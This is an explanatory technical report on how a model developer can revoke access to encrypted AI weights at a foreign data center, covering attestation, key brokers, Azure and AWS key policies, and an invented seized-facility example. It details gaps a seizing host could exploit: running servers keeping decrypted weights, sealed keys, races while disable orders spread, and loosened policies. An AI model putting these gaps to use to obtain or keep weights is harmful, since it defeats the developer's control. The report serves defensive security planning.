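# How a model developer can revoke access to weights hosted abroad, and which copies each action reaches

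## Encrypted weights on a foreign host's hardware: who holds which copy

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its training produced. Anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model, so the company that trained it (the developer) has reason to guard them. To run the model on someone else's machines in a data center abroad, the developer can ship the weights as an encrypted file and keep the master keys at home. The host is the party with physical control of the building. Normally this is a cloud company or a state-backed operator, but after a seizure it is the government or armed force that took the site. Revocation is anything the developer can do from outside to make the weights in that building unusable or to keep the host from getting newer ones.

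Encrypted weights must be decrypted before the model can run, because a processor needs both the weights and the model's inputs unencrypted to multiply them. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as too immature for models of this size. The decryption key therefore has to reach the host's building. What the developer can take back later depends on where that key went and which machines have used it.

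### Hosting in the Gulf in 2026

American developers are looking abroad partly because 70% of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. The United States has also eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A Commerce Department rule in force since July 10, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies, eight American companies (including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and two Emirati companies (G42 and Core42) receive advanced AI chips and servers there without an export license. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. Other companies in the UAE still need a license or their own approval. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*,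 Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) call the rule a significant relaxation and find it unclear what the United States got in return.

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus led by G42, with 200 megawatts due to start up in 2026. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials are considering underground halls and a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. G42 said work was going as planned. Dispersal would protect computing capacity from missiles, but the developer would have to track weights and keys in more places. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data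 centers overseas* (2026) describes risks that exist even without an attack. Host governments have legal power to make companies disclose data or alter operations, and they gain leverage over facilities that cost too much to move. In the extreme case, the host seizes the facility and controls the hardware, the disks and staff access, so only encryption keeps it from obtaining the weights.

### Protected memory on the processor and the GPU

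Confidential computing lets a developer run a model on a foreign host's hardware without simply handing over the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor or GPU whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware blocks the operating system from accessing that memory and disables debugging tools that could expose it.

NVIDIA describes a full system of this kind in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, last updated on June 1, 2026. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a cluster of servers. The design relies on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, processor features that turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 among the supported GPUs. Every GPU in a server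 must be in confidential mode, and if a model needs several GPUs, all of them go to one virtual machine.

In the two-TEE arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a program in the processor's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its private memory. The developer therefore depends on the hardware and firmware of two chips, often from two vendors, and on the software in the virtual machine. These are part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the weights to stay protected. A flaw in any part of the TCB can expose the weights, even if the file's encryption is perfect.

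### Attestation, the key broker and the two keys

A developer in California cannot see what is running on a server in Abu Dhabi, so it relies on attestation instead. When the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs these hashes, called measurements, together with facts about the chip and its firmware. The signing key's certificate traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so forging an attestation would require a genuine chip's private key.

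A service called the verifier checks this evidence against the certificates, lists of revoked certificates and the measurements that the parties registered beforehand. Another service, the key broker, releases a decryption key if the verifier's result meets the written conditions in the key-release policy. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that the verifier can pass the GPU part of the evidence to a remote service that NVIDIA runs, so the chip vendor may have a part in deciding whether the server gets its key.

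The key itself usually comes in two layers. A data key *D* encrypts the weights *W*, and a wrapping key *K* encrypts the data key:

*C* = Enc(*D*, *W*) and *w* = Enc(*K*, *D*)

Here *C* is the huge file of encrypted weights and *w*, the wrapped data key, is a few dozen bytes. Both can lie on the host's disks. *K* stays in a key-management service, which uses it on request but does not release it. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the server sends *w* with its attestation evidence, which includes a public key the server has just generated. The key-management service checks the evidence, uses *K* to recover *D*, and returns *D* encrypted to that public key, so only the TEE that made the request can decrypt it.

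Under this arrangement, the developer can change who gets access by editing the conditions under which *K* may be used, without encrypting a terabyte again. But once *D* has reached a server, that server no longer needs *K* to read the file. And unless the developer prepares a separately encrypted file for each site, the same *D* opens every copy of *C*.

Much then turns on where the key-management service sits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

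- The cloud provider that hosts the model can also run the key service, under the developer's account. This is convenient, but the provider could bypass the policy, and so could an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account.
- The developer can run the service on its own machine elsewhere. No cloud administrator can then edit the policy, but every key request has to cross an outside network, and the developer must build the service and its evidence checks correctly.
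- The service can run inside the same TEE as the model. The wrapping key then never leaves protected memory.

On one reading, the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) effectively requires, at its two highest security levels, that the key service run in a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host's building. Those levels are meant to defend against state-backed thieves. This placement looks much less attractive for revocation, because a developer cannot refuse to release a key that is already in the host's building. A developer worried about both theft and seizure therefore has to trade protection against one for protection against the other when choosing between an in-building and a remote key service.

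### One boot, from encrypted file to loaded model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps for the Kubernetes version of its design. Four of them come before any server starts. The developer builds and signs the workload image, meaning the program that will load and serve the model. It encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy. The software supplier and the operator register the expected measurements, and the operator prepares the servers. After that, each boot runs as follows:

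1. Kubernetes assigns the job to a server that supports confidential mode.
2. Kata Containers, open-source software that gives each job a small virtual machine of its own, starts that machine inside the processor's TEE, and the hardware measures it.
3. A program in the virtual machine, the Confidential Data Hub, requests the model's key from the key broker.
4. Another program there, the Attestation Agent, obtains a nonce (a random number for one use) from the verifier and gathers evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest system, the workload, the runtime policy and the workload's identity.
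5. The key broker has the attestation service compare all this with the registered values, the vendors' certificates and the policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The workload reads the weights inside protected memory.
8. The inference service begins to accept requests.

The server has only ciphertext until the key arrives. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a server that mounts or fetches encrypted model files and decrypts them only after attestation. The GPU must also be enabled. In an earlier version of the software, covered in NVIDIA's *Early Access* documentation, the attestation agent does this by switching the GPU into a "Ready" state during the same exchange.

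The nonce prevents the host from recording a valid answer and replaying it later. The verifier also rejects servers with unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates, or GPUs in an unapproved state. The developer or the chip vendor can change several of these criteria remotely, and most revocation works in practice by changing them so that the server's next key request fails. Revocation takes effect only at that request, and nothing in the twelve steps requires a server to contact the key broker again once it has its key and is answering users.

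What remains on the machine afterwards depends on its configuration. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* puts the model's temporary files in an in-memory file system and specifies a guest system without remote login or a root shell. If a server set up this way loses power, it is left with the encrypted file and has to repeat the boot process.

### What confidential computing leaves to the host

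In its *Introduction* to the virtual-machine version of the design, NVIDIA promises that the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights" on a customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is narrower. According to that document, the design stops an administrator from reading protected memory, copying unencrypted weights from a disk or attaching ordinary debugging tools. It does not cover side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example), physical attack, vulnerable code inside the protected machine, or a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

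The operator also controls whether anything runs. It can always remove the model by deleting the job, and it can refuse to schedule the job or block the network. But an operator that wants to keep the model can leave the servers on and disconnect the network link that would carry the developer's revocation commands. Servers that depend on an outside key broker cannot start without a connection, but those already running do not need one.

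The most important exclusion here is physical attack. NVIDIA's overview of the container software puts most physical attacks out of scope and advises operators to keep the servers in physically secure data centers. That advice makes sense against a thief or a dishonest technician, but in a seized facility the attacker controls the physical security. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic quotes the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, as aiming for protection under which an attack is "not an economically or logically viable" path. A government with a laboratory, months of time and a frontier model within reach will judge that viability differently from a commercial rival. NVIDIA's published guarantees therefore don't cover a seized facility, though this doesn't mean that a host can open the chips on the day it takes the building.

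### The kinds of copy

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights. A building can hold copies of the same checkpoint in several states at once, and a revocation step that disables a copy in one state may not affect copies in another.

A stored copy is the encrypted file on a disk, in a cache or in a backup, with or without the wrapped data key beside it. It is useless without the data key. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps the ciphertext until the key service is compromised or the cipher is broken.

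A running copy is the set of weights decrypted in the protected memory of a server that is switched on. The host cannot read these weights by ordinary means, but it may well be able to use the model. If it controls the gateway through which the server accepts requests, it can send the model questions and get answers.

Some stored copies are locally recoverable, meaning that their key can be obtained inside the facility without outside help. One way to create such a copy is sealing, in which a chip encrypts the data key under a secret of its own, so that only the same chip, normally with the same software loaded, can recover it. Another is to put the key broker on the premises. In the virtual-machine edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer places the keys and the release policy in a key-management service at the customer's site. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*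 describes a validated setup with the security company Fortanix in which the key service can be either online or managed by the customer, and operators of sites without an internet connection can store the GPU verification data in advance.

An on-site broker lets the servers restart during an outage, so a hospital or ministry doesn't lose its model when a cable breaks, as happens in regions under missile attack. But it also lets them restart after a seizure. The developer may still formally control the broker's policy, as NVIDIA recommends for protecting the model, but once the host cuts the connection, the last policy the broker received stays in force.

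An extracted copy is one that has left protected memory, either as the weights themselves or as the data key that decrypts them. The two differ little for a host, which already has the encrypted file on its disks and lacks only the key, typically 32 bytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes frontier weights as unusually defensible because terabyte-scale files are hard to move out of a building covertly, but a host that controls the building has no need to move them covertly. After extraction, no key broker or certificate list can stop the host from running the weights on any hardware that is big enough.

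The host has neither the file nor the key for checkpoints the developer has not yet delivered, so the developer still has complete control over them.

### An invented facility

The following facility is invented, and so are its numbers. It serves as the example from here on.

A developer has placed a 1-terabyte checkpoint at a site abroad with 500 servers, each with eight B200 GPUs. Each server has well over a terabyte of GPU memory, so it can hold the whole model. The RTX Pro 6000 machine on which NVIDIA and Fortanix validated their setup has about 760 gibibytes, too little to hold the model. All 500 servers use the same data key and can read the encrypted file from the site's storage. A backup of the encrypted file is stored at a second site. The developer keeps the wrapping key and runs its key broker in its home country.

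Then the host government seizes the building. At that moment, 400 servers are running the model. Another 60 are off and need the data key from the developer's key broker to start it. The remaining 40 are also off, but they can start the model without the broker because the developer had sealed a copy of the data key to each server's processor in case of network outages. If any of the 400 running servers restarts, it will also need the broker.

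| Part of the example | Kind of copy | What the host still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 servers, on | Running | To use the model: control of the gateway. To take the weights: a way into protected memory |
| 60 servers, off | Stored | The data key, which the developer's broker must release |
| 40 servers, off | Locally recoverable | Nothing, if the original chips and software start normally |
| Backup at the second site | Stored | The data key |
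| The developer's next checkpoint | Not yet delivered | The file and its key |

No extracted copy of the weights exists when the soldiers enter the site. The host can use up to 440 of the 500 servers (88%) without the developer's help, as long as the 400 already running stay on. If power fails across the site, that number drops to the 40 that can start without the developer. If a technician extracts the data key from even one server, the host can decrypt both the file in storage and the backup, and it no longer matters that 60 of the servers need the developer's help to start.

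## Withdrawing the key-release policy

When the soldiers take the example site, the 60 servers that are off still have genuine chips and approved software. If someone switches them on while the network link is up, their attestation evidence will still match the policy, because attestation shows what a server is running and seizing the building doesn't change that. The developer's key broker would therefore send the data key to all 60 unless the developer tells it to stop.

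Withdrawing the key-release policy is the action the developer controls most directly, because it needs neither the chip vendor nor the host. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says a system must "fail closed", meaning that it withholds the key whenever the evidence, the policy or the reference values do not match. The developer can create such a mismatch without touching the host's machines.

### Ways to refuse a key

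The simplest way to stop key release is to disable the wrapping key *K*. Every request that needs *K* then fails, including requests from sites the developer still trusts. The developer can enable *K* again later, so this also suits a seizure that is suspected but not confirmed.

The developer can also leave *K* enabled and change the policy so that no evidence satisfies it. In Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud key-management service, the policy applies only to release, the operation that sends a key into a TEE. According to Microsoft, the attestation requirement applies to release, while decrypting and unwrapping are separate operations with their own permissions. An account with permission to unwrap could therefore still have the vault recover the data key after this change, unless the developer disabled *K*.

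A developer can make a narrower change by removing one software measurement from the policy's approved list. Developers also need to do this when they find a flaw in a version of their serving program. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes a related case, in which an emergency repair changes a measured component. The operator can relaunch the virtual machine, but the old policy won't release production keys to it until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. In a revocation, the approved list changes instead of the software. Every site with that build then becomes unable to restart, so the developer can target a single site only if it has already given that site its own build.

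Denying one site or one customer (a tenant, in cloud terms) also takes preparation, because the measurements are the same wherever the software runs. The developer can give each site its own account and withdraw that account's permission. Or it can wrap the same data key separately for each site:

*w*₁ = Enc(*K*₁, *D*) and *w*₂ = Enc(*K*₂, *D*)

Disabling *K*₁ then cuts off the first site and leaves the second working. But both sites still use the same *D*, so if it leaked from the second site, whoever obtained it could decrypt the file at the first. The developer can also refuse individual chips by their identity if it knows which chips are in the building.

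### A policy and the edit that closes it

Azure calls its version of this mechanism Secure Key Release. The owner attaches a policy to a key in the vault. A virtual machine obtains a signed token from an attestation service and sends it to the vault, which checks the token's claims against the policy. If they match, the vault encrypts the key with a public key from the token, so only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

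Here is a short policy in that format, written as if the example site's keys were in Azure:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [{
    "authority": "ATTESTATION-SERVICE",
    "allOf": [
      {"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement",
       "equals": "MEASUREMENT-A"},
      {"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type",
       "equals": "sevsnpvm"}
    ]
  }]
}
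```

The `authority` line names the attestation service whose tokens the vault accepts. The two claims require a particular launch measurement, for which MEASUREMENT-A is a placeholder, and a processor running AMD's SEV-SNP. To close the policy, the developer changes one value:

```json
"equals": "WITHDRAWN"
```

The developer edits the key-release policy file, replacing the required measurement with a word. A real measurement is a long hexadecimal number, so it can never equal that word. The developer then uploads the file with `az keyvault key set-attributes --policy`. The same command with `--enabled false` disables the key altogether.

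An administrator trying to withdraw the policy could loosen it by mistake, for instance by deleting the measurement condition. The remaining condition would then admit any SEV-SNP machine that the attestation service verifies. Microsoft's sample policy is nearly that loose. It requires SEV-SNP and a virtual machine that complies with Azure's rules, but it doesn't specify a software build, so a developer that copied it would have no measurement to remove.

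A policy can also contain several rules, one for each attestation service, as Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* explains. A virtual machine meets the policy if it satisfies any one of them, so the developer has to withdraw them all. The machine also needs the release permission. Withdrawing that permission from one machine's account blocks only that machine.

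Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a policy can exclude a single value, which might be neater than rewriting the list. *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* includes a `notEquals` operator for this, but according to the company's walkthrough for confidential virtual machines, only `equals` works. A developer planning to rely on exclusion should test it first.

Rotating a key creates a new version, but the wrapped data key on the host's disk may still depend on an older one. The command changes only the latest version unless the administrator specifies another, while a release request can specify an older version. Disabling the latest version could therefore leave the version the host needs available for release.

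Azure's release operation exports the vault key itself. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the wrapping key *K* never leaves the key service, and the server receives only the data key *D*. If a developer on Azure uses the exported key as *K*, each server that has passed attestation holds *K* in its protected memory. That server could then recover any other data key wrapped under *K*, even after the developer disables the vault's copy.

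### Immutable policies and expiry dates

The owner of an Azure key can mark its release policy immutable. According to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, the reference for the commands above, nobody can change such a policy afterwards. Policies are mutable by default. A good reason to lock one is that an intruder who takes over an administrator's account then can't add a measurement for software that copies the weights out.

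The lock also prevents the developer from removing a measurement or closing a rule. The developer can still disable the key with its separate enabled switch or withdraw permission to release it. If each site has its own key, the lock matters little, because the developer can disable the key for just that site. If all sites share one key, the developer must either withdraw permissions account by account or disable the key, which prevents every site from restarting until the developer has moved the trusted ones to a new key.

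On Azure, a key's expiry date does not cut off access. Expired keys still work for release, unwrapping and decryption so that owners can recover old data, and Microsoft points to the enabled switch for cutting off access. Amazon's cloud, AWS, lets customers import their own key material, and its *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* lists letting that material expire among the actions that make a key unusable. A developer using imported material on AWS could set a short expiry and keep renewing it, so that access would lapse without an order if the developer were unable to act.

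### How quickly a disable order takes effect

Large key services run on many machines, and a change takes time to reach them all. The delays below come from the providers' documentation: Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, Microsoft's *Enable multi-region replication on Azure Key Vault Managed HSM* and the Russian provider Yandex Cloud's *Key consistency*.

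| Service and order | Stated delay |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud: disable a key version | Usually up to 1 minute; several hours in exceptional cases |
| Google Cloud: remove an account's permission | Seconds |
| AWS: change a key | Usually less than a few seconds; sometimes several minutes |
| Azure Managed HSM in two regions: update a key | Up to 6 minutes |
| Yandex Cloud: make a key inactive | Up to 3 hours |

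Google Cloud recommends removing permission to use a key when the delay in disabling it matters. Doing so is no faster on Azure's two-region service, where Microsoft gives the same six-minute delay for role changes. On Google's service, enabling a key version takes effect immediately, so an intruder with permission to do that could undo a withdrawal faster than it took effect.

In the example, a server requests its key before it reads the weights. A host that expects the order could therefore switch on all 60 servers and collect the key while the order is still spreading, even if that takes only a minute. The developer can prevent this because it runs the broker. If it blocks the site at the broker first, the servers can't get the key, and the developer can disable the key behind the broker a few minutes later.

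### What NVIDIA's acceptance tests check

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists emergency disablement of key release among the events the operators' runbook covers. One acceptance test has the model provider disable the key. Decryption should then fail "during boot or startup", and the service should not run "with stale access". The tester keeps the record of the denied request, the key's identifier, the policy version and the startup error.

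This test covers only startup. A startup error can't show whether a server that loaded the model an hour earlier would also stop, though the phrase about stale access might suggest that it would.

AWS documents the same limit for encrypted disks. When a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a virtual machine, Amazon's hardware obtains the disk's data key and keeps it while the disk stays attached. Disabling the wrapping key during that time has no immediate effect on the disk, but if someone detaches the disk, trying to attach it again will fail. Similarly, a model server that already has its data key can keep answering requests after the developer disables *K*.

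Other tests in NVIDIA's list check whether a host could get around a refusal. The virtual machine must not receive the key if someone has changed its disk image or its number of virtual processors, or if the GPU is not in confidential mode. If the key service is unreachable, the workload must fail with an error, so disconnecting the server doesn't make it fall back to a weaker check.

Denied requests also give the developer evidence that someone tried to start a server after the withdrawal. NVIDIA's design logs each key-release decision with the virtual machine's identity, the policy version and the reason for any failure. If no requests arrive, the developer learns much less, because the servers may be off or may already have their keys.

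### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for attaching release conditions to a set of weights. It addresses cases where customers want valuable models on infrastructure they control, including national clouds, and the developer has no technical way to enforce its contract there (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

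The manifest identifies the weights, the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence a server must supply. The developer and the custodian, who operates the key-release service (the broker), both sign the policy. When a server requests the key, the broker sends a single-use challenge. The server returns evidence tied to that challenge and to a temporary public key. The broker checks the manifest, the certificates, the measurements, the age of the evidence and any revocations, then encrypts the model key to that public key. Someone who relays another server's valid evidence therefore receives an encrypted key they cannot decrypt.

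Requiring two signatures makes it harder for either party to loosen the conditions alone. It could also slow a withdrawal, because a developer that wants a stricter manifest needs the custodian to sign it and load it into the broker. The developer could instead use the revocation check, which needs no new signature but still depends on the custodian's broker applying the latest revocations.

Besides a check at startup, the specification requires a server to renew its authorization at a set interval. If the authorization lapses, the server must stop serving and wipe its key. Disconnecting the network would then lead to a shutdown, because the server could no longer renew. But the protected software has to carry out the shutdown, and it needs a clock that the host cannot slow or set back. Siddique warns that a state change in a Python program does not prove that production memory has been cleared.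 Even after the key is wiped, the decrypted weights would remain in GPU memory unless the program clears them too.

The public test suite has 91 cases, which Pogorelec breaks down into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. All 91 passed when Siddique ran them. In a separate demonstration, the software released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a modified one.

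These results show that the reference code follows its own rules. The tests use synthetic certificates and don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence, and the demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Those runs are better evidence about hardware, but they don't cover the B200s in the example.

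Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip. An attacker with that key could sign false evidence claiming any measurement still on the approved list, so removing one measurement might not be enough to stop them. Disabling *K* would stop them, because a disabled key stays unavailable whatever evidence they present.

### Who runs the broker and the verifier

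For withdrawing the key-release policy, control of the broker matters more than control of the verifier. If the developer holds *K* and runs the broker, it can refuse a key request even when the verifier has approved the server. If the broker runs on the host's premises, the developer can only send it an order to stop releasing the key, and NVIDIA's test with the disabled key assumes that the broker receives that order.

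The custodian in OPAQUE's scheme raises the same problem. A custodian inside the host country would be convenient for the customer, but a government that can seize a data center can probably also compel a local company to keep releasing keys. A custodian in the developer's own country could refuse, but every restart would then depend on an international connection.

Changing the verifier's rules withdraws access more slowly if the broker accepts old results. A token from Azure's attestation service is valid for eight hours, and Microsoft's sample policy doesn't check the nonce. If the developer tightened the attestation service's rules but not the vault's policy, a server with an earlier token could still obtain the key until the token expired. Closing the vault's policy avoids this, because the vault checks even old tokens against the new conditions. Azure customers can run a private instance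 of the attestation service instead of Microsoft's shared one, but a developer should not list an instance that the host administers, because the host could use it to approve a machine that the developer hasn't approved.

A developer that uses a cloud company's key service can keep the key material elsewhere. AWS supports external key stores, in which the customer's own key manager answers requests from Amazon's service. Disconnecting the store makes the key unusable, so the developer can use its own equipment to refuse key requests even if Amazon's policy settings are wrong.

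### The 60 servers and the 40

Suppose the developer blocks the example site at its broker as soon as it learns of the seizure, and then disables *K*. The 60 servers that need the broker can still boot, but they receive no data key and have only the encrypted file. The backup at the second site stays encrypted too. The 400 running servers keep working, but the broker will refuse the data key to any that restart.

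The order has no effect on the 40 servers with sealed keys because they never send the broker a request. The host therefore keeps up to 440 working servers, compared with 500 if the broker had kept answering requests. If the developer had not sealed those 40 keys, the order would have blocked 100 servers instead of 60, but those 40 servers would also have been unable to restart during an ordinary network outage.

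## Copies already decrypted in running servers

The 400 servers that were running the model when the soldiers arrived no longer need the developer's key broker. Each has its own copy of the data key *D*, which the developer can't take back. Even erasing that copy would not stop the model, because the GPUs compute with the decrypted weights and use neither *D* nor the wrapping key *K* to answer questions.

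### Amazon's encrypted disks

Encrypted AWS disks behave similarly, since disabling the wrapping key has no effect on a disk until someone detaches it. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* advises customers who want to end access to detach the disk before disabling the key. The developer's equivalent would be to shut down the 400 servers before closing the broker, but after a seizure the host decides whether they shut down. A model server is also harder to stop than a disk, because it has already decrypted the weights and no longer needs a key, whereas Amazon's hardware needs the data key for every read and write, so a disk is unusable as soon as that key is gone.

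### Crashes, resets and reboots

A power cut or a restart of the protected virtual machine ends a running copy, and the server must then request *D* from the broker again.

*LUMEN* (2026), a paper on failure recovery in model serving, says that servers that run models share their hardware with training clusters and suffer the same faults. It lists memory errors, overheating and driver resets on the GPU, and kernel panics, power events and planned reboots on the host machine. A host that wants to keep the model can postpone planned reboots and install backup power, but memory errors can still occur at any time.

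Many faults do not remove the key. NVIDIA's driver reports GPU faults as numbered XID codes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training cluster with 504 B200 GPUs, sorts these faults by the repair they need. A GPU that has lost its connection to the server (code 79) requires rebooting the whole server. An error on NVLink, the connection between GPUs (code 145), requires resetting the GPU. A memory page fault (code 31) requires only restarting the program. After a GPU reset or a program restart, the virtual machine may still be running, and if its software kept *D*, it can decrypt the file again without contacting the broker.

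The developer decides when it writes the software whether a server can reload the weights without a new key request. If the program wipes *D* after loading the weights and leaves no decrypted files in memory, every reload needs a new request, which a closed broker will reject. The drawback is that, even in normal times, a server can't recover from a crash without a working international connection.

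Operators have good reasons to keep weights in memory when a serving program crashes. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system in which a separate process on each GPU owns the memory that holds the weights. After a crash, the weights stay in place and a standby program takes over in less than seven seconds, compared with 80 to 157 seconds for an ordinary restart. At a foreign site, this feature would remove most of the occasions when a server has to go back to the broker.

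Copying weights between servers could be worse for the developer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system at Meta in which GPUs recovering from a fault fetch the current checkpoint directly from healthy ones. If the serving program had the same feature, the 400 servers could restore one another after the broker closed, and perhaps start the 60 that are off.

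Reloading the GPU driver also erases weights in confidential mode. The driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU. NVIDIA (2025) explains that this shutdown destroys the keys protecting traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and that the GPU accepts new keys only after a reset that scrubs it. NVIDIA therefore recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded. With persistence mode off, a crash of the only program using a GPU would wipe the weights from it, although *D* might survive in the processor's memory.

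The guide also warns against clearing the GPU's "ready" state after attestation, because the driver then can't load again until someone resets the entire virtual machine. A developer might use this by having the protected program clear the state once the model is running, so that the next driver reload would force that reset and a new key request. The guide doesn't cover what would happen to work already running on the GPU, so the developer would need to test this.

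### Encryption limits on the link to the GPU

The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using session keys unrelated to *D*. An AES-GCM key is safe for only a limited amount of use. In its February release notes for the H100, NVIDIA (2024) told users to restart the virtual machine once they reached the standard's limit on key use, because the software could not yet replace the session keys while running.

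Those notes advise a limit but do not make the machine stop there. Past the limit, an attacker who records the encrypted traffic has a better chance of breaking the key, so a host that wants the weights has good reason to ignore the advice.

The notes also describe a limit that does stop the model. Each transfer needs a number, called an initialization vector, that must never repeat under the same key. When a transfer channel runs out of these numbers, transfers fail, the application crashes and the user has to restart the virtual machine. In the example, that restart would send the server back to the closed broker.

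NVIDIA had removed this limit only in part by August 2025. Its notes for the 580 drivers that month (NVIDIA, 2025) still list the crash for servers that give eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) to one virtual machine, and those servers still can't replace their session keys. The notes cover the newer Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, only with one GPU per virtual machine, and these can't replace their keys either. NVIDIA now describes B200 servers that run up to eight GPUs together in confidential mode, as the example's servers do. It has also released newer drivers, including *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026), so a developer has to check whether the limit applies to the exact version it deploys.

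Even where the limit applies, it may be too distant to matter. The initialization vector has 96 bits, but NVIDIA's notes don't specify how many of them count transfers. If 32 bits did, a channel making 1,000 transfers a second would reach the limit in about 50 days. With 64 bits, it would take more than 500 million years. The host can also delay reaching the limit by sending the model fewer questions.

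### Suspending or moving a running machine

A host that expects a power cut would like to save the running virtual machine to disk and resume it later. NVIDIA supports this for ordinary virtual GPUs, which several machines can share. In confidential mode, however, NVIDIA's checkpointing tool fails with "operation not supported", according to a user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*. An undated reply confirms that neither checkpointing nor live migration (moving a virtual machine while it runs) works in this mode. It explains that a malicious infrastructure owner could migrate the data to its own machine, but adds that NVIDIA is investigating the feature.

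NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* also rules out live migration with GPU passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a whole GPU. All the confidential modes in the August 2025 notes use passthrough. So unless the developer's own software passes weights between servers, the host can't move any of the 400 running copies to a safer building or duplicate one onto an idle machine, and the number of running copies can only fall.

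Support for migration may still be added. *Supporting Live Migration of Confidential VMs in KVM* (Gupta and Lendacky, 2023) outlines plans for the processor side. AMD would use a trusted service inside the protected machine, and Intel would use a separate virtual machine for migration. If NVIDIA adds the GPU side, the developer will have to make sure that this trusted component cannot move the model without the developer's permission.

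### How many servers would still be running

Published fault rates give a rough estimate of how long the running copies would last. Let *M* be the number of GPU-days per fault that forces a restart, where one GPU running for one day is one GPU-day. A server with *g* GPUs then has *g*/*M* such faults a day on average. If faults are independent and their rate stays constant, the probability that a server is still running after *t* days is

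*S*(*t*) = exp(−*g*·*t*/*M*)

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Lablup puts the cluster at up to 16,384 GPUs, so *M* ≈ 16,384 × 54 / 419 ≈ 2,110 GPU-days. For a server with eight GPUs, *S*(30) = exp(−240/2,110) ≈ 0.89 and *S*(90) = exp(−720/2,110) ≈ 0.71. About 284 of the example's 400 servers would still be running after 90 days.

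Survival is higher in some newer data and lower in others. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs, and one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 GPUs. The table applies these rates to servers with eight GPUs. The last row uses data from a cluster that serves models instead of training them.

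| Source of the fault rate | *M*, in GPU-days | Running after 30 days | Running after 90 days | Left of 400 after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, about 16,000 GPUs | 2,110 | 89% | 71% | 284 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 3,480 | 93% | 81% | 325 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 1,250 | 83% | 56% | 225 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 1,630 | 86% | 64% | 257 |
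| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, confirmed GPU resets only | 38,600 | 99% | 98% | 393 |

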